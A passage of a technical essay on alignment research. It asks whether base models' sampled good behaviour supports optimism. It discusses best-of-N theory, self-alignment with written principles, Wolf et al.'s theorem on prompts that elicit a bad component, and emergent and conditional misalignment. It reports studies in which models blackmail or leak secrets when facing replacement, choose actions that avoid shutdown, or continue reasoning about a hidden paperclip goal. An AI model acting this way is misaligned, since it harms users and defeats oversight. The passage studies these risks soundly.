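Real training may fall far short of the billionfold ratio, which is an upper limit. In one RAFT run with K = 32, the average reward rose from 0.77 to 2.29. Choosing the best of 32 responses from the starting model would have given 3.43. Runs with this K typically took 10 to 12 rounds, so all the rounds together raised the reward less than one perfectly learned round would have. Researchers can measure how far a model has moved by sampling responses from the final model and comparing each one's probability under the final model with its probability under the base model.

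### When theory predicts success

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, analyzed a version without an outside filter. For each prompt x, the base model writes N responses, and the researcher keeps the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Fine-tuning on these responses should produce a model that almost always gives y*, the base model's single most probable response. The cost depends on

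C = average over prompts of 1 / p₀(y* | x)

where p₀ is the base distribution. C is the average number of draws needed to find y*. Huang and colleagues proved that training succeeds on all but a share ε of prompts with about C/ε samples per prompt, given enough prompts and a network that can represent the selected responses. They also proved that, in the worst case, the total number of samples must grow roughly in proportion to C for any method that draws a fixed number per prompt.

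A few prompts can dominate this average. If y* has a probability of 10% on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, C is about 10,000. A researcher who could tolerate failure on that prompt would need far fewer samples. In long free text, even the most probable response may be extremely rare, so Huang and colleagues also proved versions of their results in which responses nearly as probable as the top one count as successes.

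The theory explains how a model can improve without outside information if its most probable responses tend to be its best. It is less useful for rare behavior. If a base model usually complies with dangerous requests, choosing its most probable response will usually make it comply even more often. A test for rare refusals therefore needs an outside filter, which adds information.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied best-of-N with an outside reward. They compared the base model with a target model that performs the task well, using a quantity they call the coverage profile:

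Cov_N = probability that target(y | x) / base(y | x) ≥ N, for responses y drawn from the target

A low value is good because it means the base model rarely gives the target's responses less than 1/N of the probability the target gives them. They proved that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. If the target consists of the base model's own accepted responses, the ratio is 1/p for each one, where p is the per-sample rate on that prompt. Cov_N is then the share of prompts with a per-sample rate of 1/N or lower, which an experimenter can estimate by sampling.

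The "coverage principle" in the title is the further result that next-token prediction tends to produce models with good coverage of their training data, even when average prediction error is a poor guide to performance. The argument relies on the assumption that the pretraining data include good responses to the task at a reasonable rate. That is plausible for school mathematics, but for honest refusals by an assistant, it is much of what a sampling test is meant to establish. The proof also concerns selecting responses, and for reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, the paper states only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

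### Refusals, honesty and written principles

In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a true base model, LLaMA-65B, to behave as an assistant using self-generated data. They relied more on the prompt than on a filter. The prompt contained 16 written principles and five worked examples, about 1,800 tokens in all. LLaMA answered questions, most of which it had generated itself. Sun and colleagues removed low-quality responses, then fine-tuned the original model on about 259,000 question-response pairs, without the principles or examples.

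They tested the model by having it choose the better of two responses. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 91% on harmlessness but only from 72% to 74% on honesty. With about 50 comparisons in each category, the honesty gain amounts to about one question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 57% to 74%, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 53% to 57%. Most of the additional truthful answers therefore told the user little. (These figures are for the version before a final step that trained the model to write longer answers.)

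The principles and examples also carried information into the training data. Under one principle, the assistant should discourage illegal or harmful activity. In one example, it declines to predict who will be president in 2025 because its knowledge ends in 2021, so the prompt described and demonstrated an honest refusal. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 1,800 tokens can carry up to about 27,000 bits. A filter that accepts 1 in 64 samples supplies at most 6 bits per accepted example, so it would need about 4,500 examples to supply as much.

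The experiment is good evidence that LLaMA could follow a written description of harmless behavior well enough to produce useful training data, but it does not show how often the model would behave that way with a plain prompt. Not all the training text came from LLaMA, because Sun and colleagues also added 910 question-and-answer pairs from Vicuna, another chatbot project, to teach the model how to identify itself.

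*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that combines written principles with stronger selection. The researchers gave Qwen 3.6-27B a document describing how it should behave. The model wrote about 14,000 prompts, most of them moral or safety dilemmas, and then 16 responses to each. It also graded the responses, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best ones. In a test where an email agent facing replacement could use blackmail or leak secrets, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. The model wrongly refused about 1% of safe requests both before and after training, so it had not simply become more likely to refuse.

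Most of this improvement probably came from the document. In a comparison run, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on one unfiltered response per prompt, written with the document in view, and the misalignment rate still fell to 11.6%. That run used a simpler set of prompts, so the difference between 11.6% and 3.8% does not isolate the filter's effect. Zhang and colleagues call Qwen 3.6-27B their base model, but it had already received post-training, so its results cannot show what pretraining alone provides.

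A more direct test could start with Olmo-3-7B, the base model that refused unsafe requests in 56% of samples and safe look-alikes in 5.5%. Researchers would sample it without principles or a supplied apology, then train it on only its refusals of unsafe requests and its helpful answers to safe ones. At those rates, the filter would add only about 0.8 bits of information per refusal, and about 0.1 bits per answer if nearly all the responses to safe requests that weren't refusals were helpful. If the trained model then reliably refused new unsafe requests and still answered new look-alikes, most of its selectivity would have come from the base model.

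### The controls

A convincing version of the test needs several comparison runs, with the same starting model and the same amount of training.

| Control | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Train on unfiltered samples | To see what fine-tuning, the prompt and the decoding settings do without a filter |
| Keep the same number of samples per prompt, chosen at random | To see whether it matters which responses the filter keeps |
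| Train on accepted responses from another model | To see whether the network can learn the behavior from different text |
| Use one round with the same total number of samples | To see whether success depends on repeated selection |
| Test new prompts on which the base model never succeeded | To see whether the behavior spreads to prompts where sampling had not found it |

Training on unfiltered samples should have little effect, because a model that perfectly learns its own output distribution does not change. Sampling at a low temperature or with extra instructions in the prompt can still cause a change, so unfiltered training is a necessary control. Gulcehre and colleagues ran this control for translation. The average reward was 70.9 at the start, 71.9 after training on all the samples, and 77.8 after training on the filtered ones, so the filter accounted for most of the gain. A second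 round of sampling and filtering raised the reward to 83.1, but it also doubled the number of samples.

Singh and colleagues compared repeated rounds of training with a single round that used more samples. On the MATH benchmark, three rounds brought the larger PaLM 2 model to 41.9%, while one round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and further rounds lowered the scores. Since a single selection from the original model produced most of the improvement on these tasks, the results are better evidence about that model than five rounds of selection would be.

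Training a model on another model's samples can show how much its own samples lack. When Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo on selected responses from a LLaMA model, it reached a reward of 0.74, compared with 0.21 when they trained it on its own responses. GPT-Neo could therefore learn better behavior than it learned from its own samples. PaLM 2, however, learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones when trained on about 5,000 math questions with one solution each.

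The most demanding control tests the fine-tuned model on prompts where the base model failed in every one of, say, 1,000 samples. A second batch of base-model samples on the same prompts would show how many of those failures were due to chance. If the fine-tuned model succeeds on most of the remaining prompts, it has generalized the behavior from prompts where the base model sometimes showed it. By the usual definition, this would count as expansion on those prompts, even though the base model wrote all the training responses.

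Success is most informative when it comes after one round of training, the filter supplies few bits of information, and training on the filtered samples works clearly better than training on unfiltered or randomly chosen ones. In that case, pretraining must have provided most of what the behavior requires. If the behavior becomes reliable only after many rounds, the result shows what selection can produce from a base model, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could already do.

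If the base model doesn't learn the behavior, the result is harder to interpret. The researchers may have accepted too few samples, trained for too short a time, or used a verifier that let in too many bad examples. The accepted responses may also have passed by accident and had nothing in common to learn. If the same base model learns the behavior from an equal number of another model's responses, the problem lies in its own samples or in the verifier that chose them. If it fails with those responses too, the experiment gives little evidence about whether the base model already had the behavior.

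## Does coverage of aligned outputs support optimism if misaligned outputs are covered too?

If a base model can learn to refuse by training on its own filtered samples, it can probably learn to deceive the same way, because its output distribution contains both kinds of response. Finding good behavior among the samples is therefore not enough to justify optimism. The relative rates of good and bad behavior matter more, and they support limited optimism about short, ordinary exchanges.

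### The case for optimism

Most of the premises come from Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, the view that post-training selects one of the many characters a base model can simulate. They give three reasons to expect post-training to reuse an existing character. First, simulating people who pursue goals is already a flexible way to produce goal-directed behavior. Second, post-training consists almost entirely of dialogues in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could have written the assistant's part. Third, neural networks probably tend to adapt mechanisms they already have, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

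If that is right, a developer whose base model usually behaves well has little left to select and little opportunity to install an unintended goal. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Alignment Pretraining* that starting post-training near the desired values could reduce the risk that a model acquires a wrong goal early and then hides it. They have not tested the idea, and they note that researchers know little about how goals form in language models.

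For filtering, the argument has a precise version. Suppose a filter accepts a share A of the base model's responses, and a bad behavior has a per-sample rate p. Even if the filter wrongly accepts every bad response,

share of bad responses among those accepted ≤ p / A

The larger the share of samples a filter accepts, the less it can raise the rate of bad outputs. If a model behaves well in 1/4 of its samples and deceives in 1/1,024, a filter that accepts all the good responses and, by mistake, all the deceptive ones produces a deception rate of 1 in 257, about four times the original rate. If good behavior were so rare that the filter accepted only one response in 1,000, up to 98% of the accepted responses could be deceptive.

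But the limit holds only for prompts that went through the filter, and only if the trained model reproduces the accepted responses in the same proportions. Fine-tuning also changes how the model responds to other prompts, which the limit doesn't cover.

Marks and colleagues claim less than one could argue from their premises. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behavior the assistant character explains. The short announcement of Anthropic's *persona selection model* states that human-like behavior "appears to be the default", but human-like behavior includes lying and holding grudges. Marks and colleagues expect that if AI systems become dangerous, the causes will be familiar human traits, such as ambition, paranoia and resentment.

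### The same model can play a villain

A model learns from pretraining text to simulate swindlers and murderous robots as well as honest professionals. In one example, Marks and colleagues supplied the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal, so it probably came from pretraining text.

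This leads to a symmetry objection. If honest responses among a base model's samples show that pretraining provides alignment, then deceitful responses equally show that it provides misalignment. Finding either kind of response therefore doesn't favor one conclusion over the other.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical treatment of a model that contains both. They write the output distribution as a mixture of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

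P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component, P₋, before the model receives any prompt. A behavior score runs from −1 for very bad sentences to +1 for very good ones. The main theorem assumes that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the components are distinguishable, meaning that the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above β on average as text from P₋ accumulates.

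A prompt written in the style of P₋ then shifts weight toward P₋. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s,

odds of P₋ = [α / (1 − α)] · [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

The logarithm of the second factor grows by more than β per sentence on average, so about ln(1/α)/β sentences make the two components equally likely. Wolf and colleagues proved that some prompt with a length of

(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences

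brings the model's average score below γ + ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. Because the length depends on the logarithm of α, making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Best-of-n sampling with a perfect scorer adds ln(n)/β. At β = 5, the low end of their estimates, choosing the best of 1,000 responses lengthens the prompt by 1.4 sentences.

Those estimates come from Llama models and put α between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. For the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the fitted values predicted that about three sentences would be enough, which roughly matched the number needed. The numbers are approximate because nobody can extract the true components from a model, so Wolf and colleagues used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins.

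The first assumption is strong, since it requires a component that misbehaves under every possible prompt. The theorem also concerns prompts that an adversary builds from the bad component's own text, which ordinary users seldom write. Similarly, if the matching assumptions hold for P₊, a long enough prompt in the style of P₊ makes the model behave well. The theorem makes this symmetry precise, but which side has the advantage in practice depends on the sizes of α and β, which must be measured.

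### Comparing the rates

Tice and colleagues provide the most direct comparison for base models. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on data that differed only in how much of it was about AI systems. They described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI, and offered it one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action usually brought some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows results on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had generated no matching training text. It also shows how many bits of selection each choice would need if the model made that choice at its average rate on every question.

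| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices | Bits to select the aligned action | Bits to select the misaligned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 40% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Most text about AI removed | 22% | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 40% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Text about aligned AI added | 6% | 0.1 | 4.1 |

Random guessing would pick the aligned action 50% of the time, so the model trained on ordinary web text had only a slight preference for it. But the two-option format may exaggerate the danger, because a model writing freely would first have to come up with the misaligned action. The added text, about 1% of the training data, made a large difference. Since base models in general have no fixed tendency, it makes sense to ask how far a particular one leans toward good conduct.

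All four models then received the same post-training. On a second set of questions, which did have matching training text, the model with added text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text, when both were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Its advantage therefore persisted after post-training. But the model with added text about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, although it had been worse on these questions before post-training. A higher rate of bad outputs in a base model therefore does not always lead to a worse model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for post-training to target.

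Evidence from free text is weaker. In one informal experiment, a writer gave DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a large open base model, some of the open-ended questions researchers use to detect misalignment, formatted as chatbot conversation logs. The published answers were typical of an ordinary assistant. They included freelance work as a way to make money quickly and a wish for world peace.

The writer had picked each answer from about two to ten candidates, mostly to avoid strange formatting. Even if only 30% of a model's responses were this good, there would be a 97% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts. One of the roughly 30 responses in total expressed a wish to kill the president, and someone who wanted to show that base models are malicious could have published that one. If all 30 had come from a single prompt, one malicious response would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from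 about 0.1% to 17%. The samples show that this base model can imitate a well-behaved chatbot, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### Rates, bits and context

In the earlier example, good conduct has a rate of 1/4 and deception a rate of 1/1,024, so selecting good conduct takes 2 bits and selecting deception takes 10. Good conduct is 256 times as likely, so the two are not symmetric in an ordinary conversation. Under ideal KL-penalized training, deceptive responses would become as common as good ones only if their reward were higher by about 5.5 times the penalty strength.

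Context can remove this advantage much faster than training can. In Wolf and colleagues' model with a β of 5, each sentence typical of the deceptive component multiplies that component's odds by about 150, so two would be enough to make it the more likely one.

Post-training may even shorten the prompt needed. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times larger in a chat model than in its pretrained version. If a base model has an α of 1 in 1,024 and a β of 4, the components become equally likely after about 1.7 sentences. If post-training reduces α to 1 in 100 million but raises β to 20, this takes only 0.9 sentences. The bad component would almost never appear unprompted, but an adversary could bring it out with less text. Wolf and colleagues present this effect as a conjecture, and their evidence covers two behaviors.

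Context can also favor good conduct. For example, Olmo-3-7B refused unsafe requests about ten times as often as safe requests that resemble them. Optimism about ordinary use requires good conduct to be common on the prompts people actually send, and some base models come reasonably close to that. Good samples are no evidence that good conduct would persist when the context favors bad conduct, which optimism about hostile use would require.

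### Why one in a million still matters

Some good behavior only has to be typical. Most users will be satisfied with a model that gives a helpful answer in 99% of conversations. But some bad behavior has to be almost nonexistent, because a model that sabotages one computer system in a million can still do serious damage if it works on enough of them.

Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure across n queries, with one response to each, as

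1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability of the behavior on query i. If every pᵢ is one in a million, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing the behavior. A billion queries would produce about 1,000 cases, and Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. To keep the chance of even one case in a billion queries below 1%, the average rate would have to be below about one in 100 billion.

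If a good behavior has a rate of 1/4 and a bad one has a rate of one in a million, the good one is 250,000 times as likely, a difference of about 18 bits. This is a strong argument that the model will usually behave well, but a weak argument against rare disasters, because the number of queries can be much larger than 250,000. How much this matters depends on the behavior, since a thousand rude replies a day would be an annoyance, while a thousand successful acts of sabotage could be a catastrophe.

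### How little training can shift the balance

The optimistic argument also assumes that a small amount of training causes a small change. Emergent misalignment is a well-documented exception. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course.

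Marks and colleagues explain this through the characters a model can simulate. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a customer's program is probably malicious or careless, so training on such examples makes malicious and careless characters more likely. Someone who writes the same code for a class is only being helpful. On this account, fine-tuning selects a character that pretraining has already provided, so it does not need to teach malice.

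Later experiments produced the effect with other data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, report it in several settings, including models without safety training. In their experiments, bad advice about health, law or car maintenance caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and shows that the effect occurs even in a model with half a billion parameters. Training a single, very small add-on to a model's parameters was enough to produce the effect.

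Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, included the control that such claims need. They fine-tuned four models on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and fine-tuned other copies on good answers in the same fields. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17 to 35% of the time, and those trained on good answers did so less than 0.5% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and medical advice, the rates were 22.9% and 0.4%. The smallest KL divergence consistent with those two rates is only about one bit per response.

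Not every reported case is convincing. A critical comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* points out that insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct misaligned in only about 4 to 6% of its answers. *Position* (2026) reports similar rates, 4.5% and 5.9%, after fine-tuning on unusual but harmless preferences, one of them aesthetic. Rates around 5% may therefore result from any unusual fine-tuning, or from a judge misclassifying odd answers as malicious. Vetter and colleagues' rates are too high, and their control rates too low, for either to explain them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues for matched harmless controls and for reporting different kinds of misbehavior separately, because one overall rate can combine very different failures.

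Most of these experiments started with models that had already received post-training. These experiments show how easily further training can redirect an assistant, not what a base model tends to do. Direct evidence from base models is limited. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) mention in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Betley and colleagues later found signs of the effect in a pretrained model. The models without safety training may have had other kinds of post-training.

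Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also checked whether harmful fine-tuning simply returns a model to its pretrained state. They sampled 50 or 100 responses per question at temperature 1 and compared how harmless the pretrained and misaligned models were on each question. On two large sets of questions, the average correlation was 0.30, or about 9% of the variation. The misaligned models still weakly reflected the pretrained model's tendencies, but the fine-tuning data and the model's earlier post-training must account for much of the rest.

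*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used artificial tasks in which each input had a normal and a misaligned output, and varied the share of misaligned outputs in pretraining. The researchers then trained each model on the misaligned outputs of one task for eight steps. When that task was hard, misalignment seemed to spread further to other tasks in models that had seen more misaligned outputs in pretraining, so in this setting, at least, coverage of misaligned outputs made a model easier to corrupt.

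But coverage of bad text is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues traced the internal features behind it to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written pages did not reliably make models misaligned, so a model can evidently learn more about villains without becoming more likely to answer like one. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had generated from the same content did reliably make models misaligned.

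Tice and colleagues' results are the most troubling for the optimistic argument. The researchers fine-tuned their four post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned. None was consistently more resistant than the others, even though the model that had seen text about aligned AI had started with the lowest rate of misaligned choices.

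Further training can hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained first on insecure code and then on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior. After 10,000 of these examples, the models rarely gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but some of the misalignment returned when the prompt resembled the original coding data. A sampling test with only the standard questions would have missed it.

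Emergent misalignment thus supports the persona selection model but makes it less reassuring. If a few thousand examples can select a bad character that the model can already simulate, then post-training needs little selection to produce good behavior or, by mistake, bad behavior. Good training data and a good filter protect the developer more than the mere presence of good outputs in the base model's distribution.

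### Goals, long tasks and behavior that training creates

Sampling is best suited to testing how a model responds in a single turn to the kinds of prompts it will usually receive. If a base model is already honest and considerate on most of those prompts, and bad responses are much rarer, it is reasonable to expect light post-training on good data to make it reliable on them. Researchers can check this by sampling the trained model.

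A goal is harder to sample than a response, because different goals can produce the same words. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that developers train to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer questions about those Games as a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The character would be honest in saying it didn't know, but the system as a whole would be deceiving the user. Someone running a sampling test would find the same response in the base model and could count it as an honest admission of ignorance.

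Long tasks give a model more chances to fail. If a model deceives at a rate of 1/1,024 per step, and the steps are independent, it will deceive at least once in 62% of tasks with 1,000 steps. In real tasks the steps are not independent. One deception makes the transcript look more like the work of a deceptive character, and Wolf and colleagues' mechanism would then make another more likely. Good early steps could make deception less likely. Samples of single responses can't show which effect is stronger, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for tests with long tasks and tools.

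Training can also create tendencies that the base model doesn't have. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between posing a harmless probability problem and asking for help poisoning a city's water. In 88% of the model's completions, the coin landed on the side that led to the harmless task, and in 1% it landed on the other side. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about one half. The new tendency was benign, but nobody could have predicted it from the base model's rates.

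Reinforcement learning can go further than this and make a model succeed where its base model almost never does. Marks and colleagues point out that networks with no pretraining have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behavior does not have to come from a simulated character. They list as an open question how much assistants will still resemble simulated characters as the amount of reinforcement learning grows. Sampling the base model can't answer this question, because the behavior would not exist until after the training.
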